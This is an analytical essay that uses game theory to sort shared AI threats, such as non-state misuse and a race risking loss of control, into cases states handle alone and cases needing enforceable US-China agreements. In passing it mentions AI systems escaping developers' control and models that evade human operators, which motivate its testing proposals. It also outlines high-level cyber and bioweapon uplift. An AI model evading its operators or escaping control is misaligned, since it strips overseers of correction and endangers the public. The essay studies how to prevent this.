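# Which shared AI threats are self-enforcing and which require binding agreements

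## When restraint holds without an enforcer

Some dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) cross borders. A terrorist in one country can use a model that a company trained in another, and an AI system that escapes its developers' control may do harm far from where they built it. A government can lower these dangers by restraint, meaning any burdensome limit it puts on its own AI developers, such as safeguards, testing, a slower pace of work, or a ban on publishing a model's trained parameters for anyone to download. But there is no world government to impose restraint on all states, so each decides for itself while watching its rivals. The most important rivals are the United States and China, which build the world's most advanced AI systems and each regard AI as critical to the contest for supremacy, according to Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and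 China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

A rival's conduct matters much more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a government is deciding whether to require its companies to stop their models from helping terrorists design a pathogen. The danger is non-state misuse, the use of AI by terrorists, criminals or other private actors to cause large-scale harm. Safeguards cost money and hinder some honest users, but the government's own citizens are among the possible victims, so it has a reason to act even if the rival state does nothing.

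Now suppose the same government is considering whether to slow its companies' race to more powerful AI. It fears loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human control in ways its developers cannot correct. The extreme case involves artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists malicious use among the large-scale risks of AI, but focuses on a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals diverge from human ones, because that threat is irreversible. A state that slows down alone is less likely to cause an accident itself, but it may lose the lead and is still exposed to an accident in its rival's laboratories.

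Political scientists studied this problem in arms control long before AI. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) traced it to the absence of any institution that can make and enforce international law. A policy that benefits every state when all follow it may be disastrous for a state that follows it alone. Because states know this, they can all end up worse off than they need be. Yet states sometimes restrain themselves without being forced to, and game theory offers a way to identify when.

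### Four patterns of choice

In game theory, a payoff is the value a player places on an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. If two states can each restrain their developers or race, each state faces four possible outcomes: both restrain, both race, it races alone, or it restrains alone. A state's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other has chosen. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein 1990) describes an equilibrium as an outcome in which neither side can improve its own position by changing its choice alone.

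An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, since both states may be stuck in one they would gladly leave together. An equilibrium choice can also be unwise. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* points out that a strategy that is best against one choice by the opponent may do badly against another.

The pattern depends on what a state would do if it knew that its rival was restraining itself, and what it would do if it knew that the rival was racing. When the states choose only once, only each state's ranking of the four outcomes matters, not how much better one outcome is than the next.

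| Pattern | Ranking, best outcome first | If the rival restrains | If the rival races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Several orders fit, such as: both restrain, restrain alone, race alone, both race | Restrain | Restrain | Both restrain |
| Stag hunt | Both restrain, race alone, both race, restrain alone | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone, both restrain, both race, restrain alone | Race | Race | Both race |
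| Deadlock (typical form) | Race alone, both race, both restrain, restrain alone | Race | Race | Both race |

In a harmony, restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of a believer in free trade who thinks open borders are best for his country even if every other country closes its own. A world of such believers would have free trade without negotiation. Oye identifies a harmony by whether a state prefers restraining alone to racing alone. That comparison changes both sides' choices at once, so it does not establish the state's best response to a given choice by the other side. The exact condition is that the state prefers joint restraint to racing alone, and restraining alone to joint racing.

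The stag hunt takes its name from a parable by Rousseau. Hunters surround a stag, and if they all hold their posts, they all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so he has no reason to leave while he trusts the others to stay. But if he expects someone else to leave, he does better to chase a rabbit himself. When AI restraint has this structure, joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each party expects the others to do.

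Stein and Jervis disagree about how hard it is to reach the better outcome. Stein thinks it is fairly easy: once each side knows the other's preferences, both will settle on the outcome they like best, with at most a treaty for reassurance. He notes that nineteenth-century states began to hand over fugitives under their own laws, and that some wanted treaties only to be sure others would do the same. Jervis is more pessimistic. A partner may misunderstand the situation, give in to a passing temptation, or suspect a third party, and anyone who voices such a suspicion makes the others likelier to defect. States face the further problems that a government cannot bind its successors and that much of what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe, which is the "security dilemma" of Jervis's title.

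In Stein's own account, a player who picks the option with the least bad worst case will race in a stag hunt, because restraining alone is the worst outcome. Jervis treats the severity of that outcome as the strongest driver of the problem, and his example is the hydrogen bomb. American opponents of a crash programme believed that their country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant almost certain catastrophe. Without such a margin, a state has to act on its fears instead of waiting to see what its rival does. Stein's optimism also depends on each side knowing how the other ranks the outcomes, and rival governments may have reasons to hide their rankings.

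Restraint is harder to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. If one talks, he goes free and his partner gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get moderate sentences. Each does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Even a suspect who knows that his partner means to stay silent has reason to talk, because he would then go free. Jervis distinguishes the two games by motive, since players in a prisoner's dilemma have offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect. Reassurance can remove the fear of being left behind, but not the hope of getting ahead. Stein, who treats arms races as prisoner's dilemmas in this part of his book, adds that signing an arms treaty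 leaves the parties in another one, over whether to comply or cheat. Such treaties therefore have to define cheating and let each side observe it.

In a deadlock there is nothing to enforce, because at least one side would rather have both race than have both hold back. In Oye's example, the United States and the Soviet Union each prefer arms racing to arms control. An observer can easily mistake this for a failure of trust. Oye advises anyone who sees conflict to suspect deadlock first. He draws on Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, which argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. A deadlock ends, if it ends at all, when a government changes its mind about what it wants. Oye mentions that in the nuclear arms talks of the early 1970s, American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet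 counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, hoping that a new understanding would change their preferences.

People often use these names loosely in discussions of AI. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, contrast the stag hunt with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards a cliff, the first to swerve loses, and both die if neither does. Chicken is a fifth pattern, in which joint racing is the worst outcome for each side. They conclude that competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt. Part of their argument rests on whether users can share a resource and whether an owner can shut others out of it, but neither property makes a situation a stag hunt. The label fits only if each government prefers joint restraint to a lead of its own. Gains from cooperation are not enough to show this, since a prisoner's dilemma has them too.

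### Three things that "binding" can mean

Calls for a "binding" agreement on AI mix three ideas. The narrowest is legal obligation. Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. A state that breaks such a treaty acts unlawfully, whatever consequences follow.

Enforcement may also mean action by an outside power, as when a court orders a debtor to pay and sends bailiffs if he refuses. Between states the nearest equivalent is the International Court of Justice, the main judicial organ of the United Nations. It can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, according to the guide *The International Court of Justice*. Article 94 of the United Nations Charter commits members to comply with the Court's decisions in their cases. If a state refuses, the other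 party may ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*. But the United States and China hold permanent seats on the Council, so either could veto enforcement against itself. The *Guide to Humanitarian Law* describes conflicts in which a permanent member's veto blocked the Council's work.

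Restraint can hold without an enforcer when no party gains by leaving the arrangement, given what the others do. Such an arrangement is usually called self-enforcing, though economists and political scientists have not always meant the same thing by the term. In Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), each party decides alone whether to continue, and stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing, which is its future gains discounted for delay and doubt. Stein uses the term more narrowly, requiring that leaving itself immediately harm the party that leaves, as it does a driver who moves to the left on a road where everyone keeps right. An arms treaty that survives because cheating would provoke a rival to rearm is therefore self-enforcing by Telser's definition but not by Stein's.

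The wider sense is the one that matters for a treaty between great powers, because it includes threats that the parties themselves carry out. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the same problem in environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce. In other settings, drafters can choose between self-enforcement and outside coercion. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* compares the two and raises the possibility that too much coercion crowds out the willingness to cooperate. Washington and Beijing do not face that trade-off with each other, since nobody can coerce them both.

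So even a signed and ratified treaty between them must rest on each side's judgment that keeping it is in its interest. The threat of reprisals can make it so, under conditions that Oye sets out. The parties must expect to go on dealing with each other and care enough about later gains. Each must be able to tell whether the other is cheating and to respond in kind. No single round may permanently change the conditions of later ones. Governments that adjust their military budgets each year roughly meet this last condition, but a government weighing a surprise attack does not, because a successful attack changes what the victim can do afterwards. A decisive lead in AI would resemble the surprise attack more than the budget, since the threat of later punishment has little force if the cheat's advantage is final.

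The legal form of a promise therefore matters less than how much the states must add before restraint is in their interest. In a harmony, they need to add nothing. Parallel domestic rules are enough, which each state adopts for its own reasons and without making them depend on the other's. In a stag hunt, each state needs credible evidence that its rival is holding back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence is not enough, and the states need an enforceable commitment, a promise backed by monitoring and by consequences strong enough that neither gains by breaking it. In a deadlock, there is no bargain to enforce.

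### The claim to be tested

States may be able to leave non-state misuse to parallel domestic rules, because each state protects itself by acting. The race that risks loss of control would need enforceable commitments, because a state that holds back alone is exposed. If so, diplomats can concentrate their limited effort on the race, and work on misuse need not wait for a treaty.

The half about racing has a good deal of support in recent work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two countries and finds that a country that holds back alone is exposed, that both benefit if both hold back, and that a deal lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. These results depend on the payoffs the model assumes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) answers the criticism that any such deal would collapse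 because defecting is too attractive, arguing that stability depends on how much the first defector improves its chance of winning. One scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has countries agreeing to slow or stop large training runs and needing verification to be sure that both sides comply. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, arguing that a regime of restraint probably needs credible deterrence, in extreme cases perhaps military force. It also suggests that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to carry out the threat.

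Sheehan takes a different view, applying the same approach to AI safety in general. He wants each government to reduce AI risks for the sake of its own security, "regardless of what the other does". The tests he wants the two countries to discuss include some for models that can discover new pathogens and some for models that can evade a human operator. He thinks binding agreements with real enforcement are probably out of reach for now, and he concedes that the parallel approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. His position is partly a judgment about what diplomacy can achieve in 2026, and an enforceable commitment can be necessary even when it is unavailable. But his position also challenges the claim, since it implies that a state has its own reasons to guard against loss of control, whatever its rival does.

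The two dangers may also be harder to separate than the claim assumes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists catastrophic malicious use among the possible results of an uncoordinated race, alongside great-power war and loss of control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that a halt in AI development would also curb misuse. If competition pushes companies to release models before their safeguards are ready, a state will uphold its rules against misuse only to the extent that it is willing to fall behind.

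## A test for sorting threats

A government that knows whether a danger counts as misuse or as loss of control still does not know which of the four patterns it faces. The pattern depends on what restraint costs, how much danger it removes, and how much of the benefit disappears if the rival races. For two similar states, five quantities are enough to work it out:

- *h* is the harm to itself that a state removes by restraining its own developers, whatever the rival does.
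- *k* is the direct cost of restraint, such as the expense of testing and the services that users go without.
- *a* is the competitive loss to a state that restrains alone, and the rival gains the same amount.
- *e* is the benefit a state receives from the other's restraint.
- *j* is an extra benefit that each state receives only if both restrain.

If the United States requires safeguards against pathogen design, *h* is the reduction in expected harm to Americans from American models, and *e* is the reduction in expected harm to Americans if China imposes the same rule on its own companies. The American rule also protects people in China, but that benefit counts in China's calculation and gives the United States no selfish reason to act.

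Both *k* and *a* are less obvious than they look. A pause saves money as well as costing it, and in *Agreements Have a Clock*, lower development costs are part of what each country gains from a joint pause. *a* assumes that being first is worth something. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a study of competition between companies, point out that latecomers can exploit the front-runner's research and may do better by waiting. But they also note that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, which would add to the loss of a state that regulates alone.

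If joint racing has a value of 0, the payoffs to each state are:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | *h* + *e* + *j* − *k* | *h* − *k* − *a* |
| **State races** | *e* + *a* | 0 |

The competitive term *a* drops out when both make the same choice, because neither then pulls ahead.

Comparing the two entries in each column gives the state's best response. If the rival races, restraint pays when *h* is greater than *k* + *a*. If the rival restrains, restraint pays when *h* + *e* + *j* − *k* is greater than *e* + *a*. Here *e* appears on both sides and cancels, leaving the condition that *h* + *j* is greater than *k* + *a*. As long as *j* is not negative, four cases follow:

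| Condition | Pattern |
|---|---|
| *h* exceeds *k* + *a* | Harmony |
| *k* + *a* lies between *h* and *h* + *j* | Stag hunt |
| *k* + *a* exceeds *h* + *j*, but *h* + *e* + *j* exceeds *k* | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *k* exceeds *h* + *e* + *j* | Deadlock |

The term *e* cancels because a state receives the benefit of its rival's restraint whether or not it restrains itself. This is the free-rider problem. Even a large benefit gives the state no reason to hold back. The size of the benefit affects only whether joint restraint is worth having, which distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a deadlock.

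If the loss from falling behind equals the gain from getting ahead, there can be no stag hunt without *j*, because the two conditions for restraint become the same and the rival's choice no longer matters. Jervis's distinction between defensive and offensive motives suggests that the loss and the gain can differ. Suppose *h* is 4, *k* is 2, and a state would lose 4 by falling behind but gain only 1 from a lead. Even without *j*, it would race if its rival raced and restrain itself if its rival showed restraint.

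### Three worked examples

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of any real danger.

| (*h*, *k*, *a*, *e*, *j*) | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Race alone | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 1, 3, 0) | 7 | 3 | 4 | Harmony |
| (1, 2, 4, 6, 2) | 7 | −5 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| (1, 2, 4, 6, 8) | 13 | −5 | 10 | Stag hunt |

In the harmony game, a state that holds back gets 3 instead of 0 if its rival races, and 7 instead of 4 if its rival also holds back. It benefits from the rival's restraint, but holding back is its better choice either way. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint is also worth 7 to each state, but a state can get 10 by racing while the other holds back, and gets −5 if it holds back alone. The value of cooperation is therefore a poor guide to whether cooperation will last.

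The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in *j*, which rises from 2 to 8. That raises the payoff for joint restraint to 13, which removes the temptation to race alone for 10. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly raises its own payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5 before concluding that the AI race is a stag hunt.

The penalty for misplaced trust is still −5, so a state in a stag hunt has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. If it puts that probability at *p* and wants the highest average payoff, it should hold back when *p* is greater than (*k* + *a* − *h*) ÷ *j*. In the example, that threshold is 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5 percent. A government that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to hold back would still race, even though both would be better off if both held back and neither wants to cheat.

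Askell and colleagues list five factors that help companies cooperate, and these correspond closely to the quantities here. The factors are high trust, large shared gains from cooperation, large shared losses if it fails, low exposure to partners who do not reciprocate, and little advantage from failing to reciprocate oneself. Trust corresponds to *p*. Exposure is the loss from restraining alone, *k* + *a* − *h*, and advantage is the gain from racing against a restrained rival, *k* + *a* − *h* − *j*. The two differ by *j*. The shared gains and shared losses become one figure, *h* + *e* + *j* − *k*, since both concern the difference between joint restraint and joint racing.

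The test is limited because it assumes two similar states. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that maps AI risks to simple games, makes the same assumption because unequal games bring differences in power or information into the question of whether to cooperate. For unequal states, an analyst has to make the comparisons separately for each and may find that restraint is the better choice for only one of them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) allows for this by giving each state its own threshold of catastrophic risk.

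### Barrett's kinds of global public good

The economist Scott Barrett has studied the same problem more broadly, for global public goods. Such a good benefits every country, including those that did not help pay for it, and one country's benefit does not reduce the others'. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett sorts these goods partly by how countries' efforts combine.

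One country's effort can be enough to remove a shared threat. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives the example of deflecting a massive asteroid, which a single country would have reason to do alone. A second deflection would add nothing, so *j* is negative and cancels *h*. The result is a game of chicken, in which each country would prefer that another act but would act if no other did. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, expects countries to undersupply such goods unless they coordinate. AI restraint seldom works this way, because one state's restraint does not stop AI development in another.

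An aggregate-effort good depends on the total that all countries contribute. Pollution control is the standard case. Each country's cut helps itself and others, and *j* is close to zero, so the result of the test depends on whether *h* exceeds *k* + *a*. Barrett cites a 1988 analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It put the benefit to the United States of cutting its own emissions, if it acted alone, at $1,373 billion, against a cost of $21 billion. If other countries also cut theirs, the American benefit rose to $3,575 billion. The United States thus stood to gain more from other countries' cuts than from its own, but the benefit of its own cuts was still 65 times their cost.

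Greenhouse gases are a harder case. Each country has an interest in cutting emissions somewhat, but by much less than the world needs. Deep cuts also raise costs for a country's industry, so production and emissions move abroad. This leakage increases *a* and reduces *h*.

A weakest-link good depends on whoever contributes least. Smallpox could return to any country as long as it survived in one, so the largest benefit, an end to vaccination, came only when every country had eliminated the disease. That benefit is a *j*. Barrett's analysis of eradication matches the test almost exactly. If eliminating a disease at home is not worthwhile while it persists abroad, but is worthwhile once every other country has eliminated it, countries face a coordination game, in which each wants to do what the others do. The stag hunt is one such game. If elimination is not worthwhile even for the last country,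 though all would gain from eradication, they face a prisoner's dilemma.

Barrett thinks coordination should have been enough to eradicate smallpox, with financial help for countries too poor to do their part. Eradication saved the United States about $150 million a year, more than the total international cost of roughly $100 million. Even so, voluntary contributions came in slowly. Barrett blames this partly on free-riding but more on governments' failure to see how much they stood to gain. So even when a test based on payoffs shows that a state has a reason to act, the state may not recognize it.

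He also counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. He expects governments to spend too little on preventing an attack and to put more into limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Some forms of misuse may therefore not be harmonies. If terrorists who cannot get help from one country's models can use another's, restraint by one state removes little danger and most of the benefit moves from *h* to *j*.

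Barrett uses "mutual restraint" for cases where countries gain if they all hold back. He discusses it as a prisoner's dilemma, with a complete ban on CFCs as his example. Every country may prefer a universal ban to none, yet each may most prefer that the others ban the chemicals while it keeps using some. The category overlaps with aggregate effort, because protecting the ozone layer belongs to both. Mutual restraint is also not always a prisoner's dilemma, since hunters in a stag hunt have to restrain themselves too. Barrett's categories help an analyst see where the benefits come from, but the pattern of incentives also depends on how large those benefits are.

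Anomaly objects that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far, for example by applying it to a ban on therapeutic cloning, which many people do not regard as a benefit. Similarly, *h* has to be the harm that a government itself sees and cares about, even if outsiders think it should care more.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

When the test identifies a prisoner's dilemma, states have to change the payoffs by agreement. No outside power can enforce the agreement and, as Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, no state has to join it. A treaty therefore has to deter states from both staying out and cheating.

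According to Barrett's chapter for the Task Force, a punishment works only if it is severe and credible. It is severe if a state does better by cooperating than by defecting and being punished, and credible if the states that have to impose it are better off doing so than not. These requirements conflict because harsher punishments usually hurt the punishers more. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes the usual mechanism in environmental treaties, in which members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves. Doing less punishes the country that left, but it also hurts the remaining members.

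This mechanism fails in a large group because the remaining members would have to wreck a valuable arrangement to punish one defector. Barrett concluded in 1994 that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* likewise finds that cooperation among many countries lasts only when there is little to gain from it, though a handful of countries should be able to gain a good deal by cooperating.

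Threats are most believable between two states. Barrett imagines the United States and Canada agreeing to clean up the Great Lakes, each on condition that the other does the same. If one resumes polluting, the other has every reason to follow, so its threat to do so is believable.

The prisoner's dilemma example shows how this could work for AI, assuming the states face the same choice repeatedly and no single round is decisive. A state that secretly races gets 10 instead of 7 for one round. Once its rival finds out, the rival will race too, because racing gives it 0 and restraint gives it −5. If both then race permanently, the state that cheated has gained 3 once and loses 7 in every later round. Each state does better by showing restraint as long as it values the next round at more than 30 percent of the present one. But permanent racing is a wasteful punishment, and both sides would be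 tempted to call it off. If they return to restraint after one round of mutual racing, that threshold rises to about 43 percent.

In this repeated game, *e* gives a state no direct reason to restrain itself, but it matters because the rival can take it away. The more states gain from each other's restraint, the more they lose if it ends, so the threat of punishment is stronger. If *e* were 0 instead of 6, joint restraint would be worth only 1 a round, and permanent punishment would deter cheating only if each state valued the next round at more than 75 percent of the present one.

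A treaty can also penalize racing itself, much as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted trade with countries outside it. Suppose a state that races while the other restrains incurs a penalty of 4. In the prisoner's dilemma example, its payoff from racing alone falls from 10 to 6, below the 7 from joint restraint. Restraining alone still yields −5, so the penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Barrett describes the same change in treaties backed by trade sanctions, where joining becomes a coordination game although the underlying problem remains a prisoner's dilemma. The penalty works only if the other state would really impose it, and trade restrictions can be costly for both states.

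### One danger, several measures

According to Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, "cooperation theorists" hold that different international issues may have different strategic structures. The issues he lists are broad, such as trade, arms control and the environment. The five quantities apply more narrowly, to a particular measure against a particular danger, and two measures against the same danger can fall into different patterns.

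CFCs are an example. Many countries had good reason to cut their use of the chemicals up to a point, whatever others did, and several banned them in aerosols years before any treaty. Deeper cuts were harder. Barrett explains that the first unit of pollution usually costs almost nothing to remove, while each further unit costs more and often brings less benefit. As the measure becomes more demanding, *k* rises relative to *h*, and a harmony can turn into a prisoner's dilemma even if the danger stays the same.

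Loss of control may also call for measures that differ this much. A government could require companies to test whether a new model evades its operators' instructions and to fix any problems they find. It could also make companies slow down the development of more powerful models. The testing requirement might resemble the harmony example, with large benefits at home and little competitive loss. The slowdown might resemble the prisoner's dilemma example, with an *h* of only 1, because testing has already removed the danger that is easiest to remove and most of the rest comes from the rival.

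If a government combines the two measures into one package and their effects add up, *h* is 7 and *k* + *a* is 9, so neither state would adopt the package unilaterally, although each would adopt the testing rule unilaterally. A negotiator who insists on settling both measures together could therefore delay a safeguard that both states would have introduced without talks.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also offers a five-part diagnosis, but applies it to AI governance as a whole. It concludes that AI governance meets all five conditions for a coordination failure, as do classic cases such as ice hockey players going without helmets. That may be a fair description of the AI race, but applying it to every AI rule would suggest that a state has to wait for others even when it would benefit from adopting a safeguard alone.

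*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) draws a finer division, separating the development of AI from its spread and its deployment. It describes nationally enforced standards as promising for deployment but less workable for development and spread, where states face a race to the bottom. The stage is a useful first guess at the pattern, but *a* depends on how much ground a state loses by following a rule. A safety test that takes two days before a model's release hardly affects the race. If the same test takes six months and the rival does not wait, it is in effect a slowdown, even if it is legally a safety test.

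## Misuse by non-state actors: why a state gains by acting alone

An AI model gives an attacker "uplift" if it lets him do something he could not do before, or do it faster, more cheaply or on a larger scale. Chan describes several forms of uplift in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. A model can search the network of a bank or power company for weaknesses and write the code to exploit them, with hundreds or thousands of copies working at once. It can impersonate a colleague in phishing messages. It can also guide an untrained person through obtaining the materials for a biological weapon and making it, which used to require an expert.

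The risk from a model depends on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, which is how Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the same collection, measures uplift. A model that tells a virologist what she learned at university gives her no uplift, so refusing to answer her prevents nothing. Qi thinks the worst dangers come from combinations, such as a biological design tool together with weak oversight of laboratories.

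The victims may well live in the country where the model was made. A criminal in the United States can use an American model against an American hospital. An attacker abroad can reach the same hospital over the internet, and a contagious pathogen released abroad could spread to the United States. Chan therefore counts preventing such attacks as a national interest of both the United States and China, and Qi writes that it is no concession to a rival. So safeguards on American models have an *h* for the United States.

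Four kinds of safeguard are available, and they differ in what they cost and in what they give away to a competitor.

| Safeguard | How it reduces uplift | Main cost | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The model declines to help with weapons or attacks | It also turns away some honest users | Honest users who switch to a less cautious model |
| Access checks | Only vetted users get the most dangerous abilities | Paperwork and delay for legitimate users | Some specialist customers |
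| Staged release | Defenders get the model first and repair weaknesses before attackers can use it | Lost sales while other customers wait | Time to win those customers |
| Secured weights | Thieves cannot copy the trained parameters and strip out the safeguards | Security staff and less convenient research | Nothing, and it finds the model harder to steal |

These costs can be worth paying even if an attack is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that one successful attack would do $1 trillion of damage in the developer's country, and that safeguards cost that country $1 billion a year, including lost sales. The safeguards are worth the cost if they lower the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. If half the attackers they stop find equal help elsewhere, the safeguards have to stop twice as many to achieve the same reduction. A government can decide without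 a precise estimate of the risk, as long as it can judge whether the reduction exceeds that threshold.

A company has less reason than a state to adopt safeguards, because it pays for them while most of the people they protect are not its customers. So a state can gain by restraining its developers even when no developer would gain by restraining itself. A government can impose the same rule on all its companies and punish those that break it, whereas no authority can do this to states.

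### Why the rival gains so little

The United States and China are competing to build more capable models and to win customers for them. A developer loses little in either contest by training its model to refuse to help make a nerve agent. It can train its next model just as fast, and can use all of the current model's abilities in its own research. The customers it loses are mostly people it does not want to serve. Securing the weights may even help a state compete, making *a* negative, because the same security measures keep out a rival's spies.

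The competitive loss grows as safeguards block more legitimate uses. Computer security is a difficult case because a company checking its own software for flaws asks many of the same questions as an attacker. If an American model refuses to answer, the company can turn to a Chinese one. A staged release causes little competitive loss if it lasts a few weeks, but one that lasts a year could let a competitor take the market.

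China's record suggests that a government can regulate its AI companies without falling far behind its competitors. According to Sheehan, China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI rules over the past four years, including mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. The early rules were meant to control information online, so they are better evidence that companies can keep innovating under registration and testing requirements than that these requirements prevent attacks.

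### Safety in parallel

Sheehan's proposal for "AI safety in parallel", in which each government acts for its own security, is based on incentives of this kind. In his view, the most important decisions are domestic and driven by national and political self-interest, and binding agreements would be a bonus.

Sheehan considers trust between the two governments unrealistic but also unnecessary. American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese assurance that Beijing takes some risk seriously, but over the course of a dialogue they can often tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about the risk and worked to guard against it. This can give them confidence that the other side understands the risk, even if they still doubt its intentions. Such confidence is useful in a harmony, because a government that understands a danger to itself has a reason to act on it.

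The exchange of testing methods that Sheehan wants is itself risky, because working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. He suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it adds to capability. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

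He would not let the dialogue become a bargain in which China does more on safety and the United States loosens its chip export controls. His reason is that safety takes sustained effort, and a government that makes a half-hearted concession will not supply it. The test suggests a further reason. A state that gains from its own safeguards would adopt them without getting anything in return, and offering it something gives it a motive to pretend that it would not.

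Castro argues in the newspaper *China Daily* that the two countries can cooperate on technical safety without shared laws or aligned regulations. They could do joint research, report incidents and run red-team tests, in which experts attack a model to find its flaws. The precedent is American and Soviet collaboration on nuclear safety during the Cold War. Such cooperation goes further than each country acting alone. Shared research can make safeguards cheaper and more effective, lowering *k* and raising *h* for both countries. A measure that neither would have adopted alone may then become worthwhile for both, even if neither makes a promise.

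Separate rules also avoid the difficulty of verification. O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make other kinds of arms control easier. Verification for the Biological Weapons Convention has proved elusive. A state that restrains its developers for its own protection does not need foreign inspectors to make it comply. However, O'Hanlon is less confident than Sheehan about the result. He supports safety standards within each country and sharing information about dangerous actors, but doubts these will be enough unless the major powers act with shared purpose.

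### How much harm safeguards prevent

All of this assumes that *h* is large, and the evidence for that is uneven. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports the most direct test for biology, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

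That should lower estimates of how much those models could help a beginner. Laboratory work takes manual skill, and a model can describe a procedure perfectly without teaching that skill. But the trial does not show that *h* is zero, because an experiment of this size can miss a modest effect, and preventing even a modest increase in the chance of a pandemic would be very important. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge might also gain more than a novice who lacks nearly all of it. The models of late 2026 are also far more capable than those the participants used.

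The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks, which a model can carry out without a person doing any physical work. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, because it was much better at hacking than earlier ones. The research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped, putting it about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

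An attacker has to find a flaw and then write code that uses it to break in. If a flaw is known but a system's owners have not yet installed the fix, the attacker just has to write the code, so a model that is better only at writing such code can still do a lot of damage. *h* is therefore substantial for safeguards on such a model, at least for a while.

How long this benefit stays substantial depends on how soon others catch up. In July, RANE's *China: Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) described GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as almost as proficient as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. That comparison covers finding flaws, where Epoch AI could not establish a clear gain for Mythos, so it does not show that GLM 5.2 had matched Mythos at exploiting them. Still, a seven-month lead over the trend is short. One company's safeguards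 mostly delay misuse, and the delay helps only if defenders use it to repair their systems.

### Misuse or rivalry?

If states gain by acting alone against misuse, some of them should already be doing so. Control over powerful models tightened in both countries in 2026, but rivalry could explain that just as well, since a state that wants to stay ahead will try to keep its best technology from its competitors. The details of each measure help distinguish the two motives. A measure against misuse should sort users by what they might do and burden people at home as well as abroad, while a measure against a rival should sort users by nationality. If the situation is a harmony, neither state should make its measures depend on the other's.

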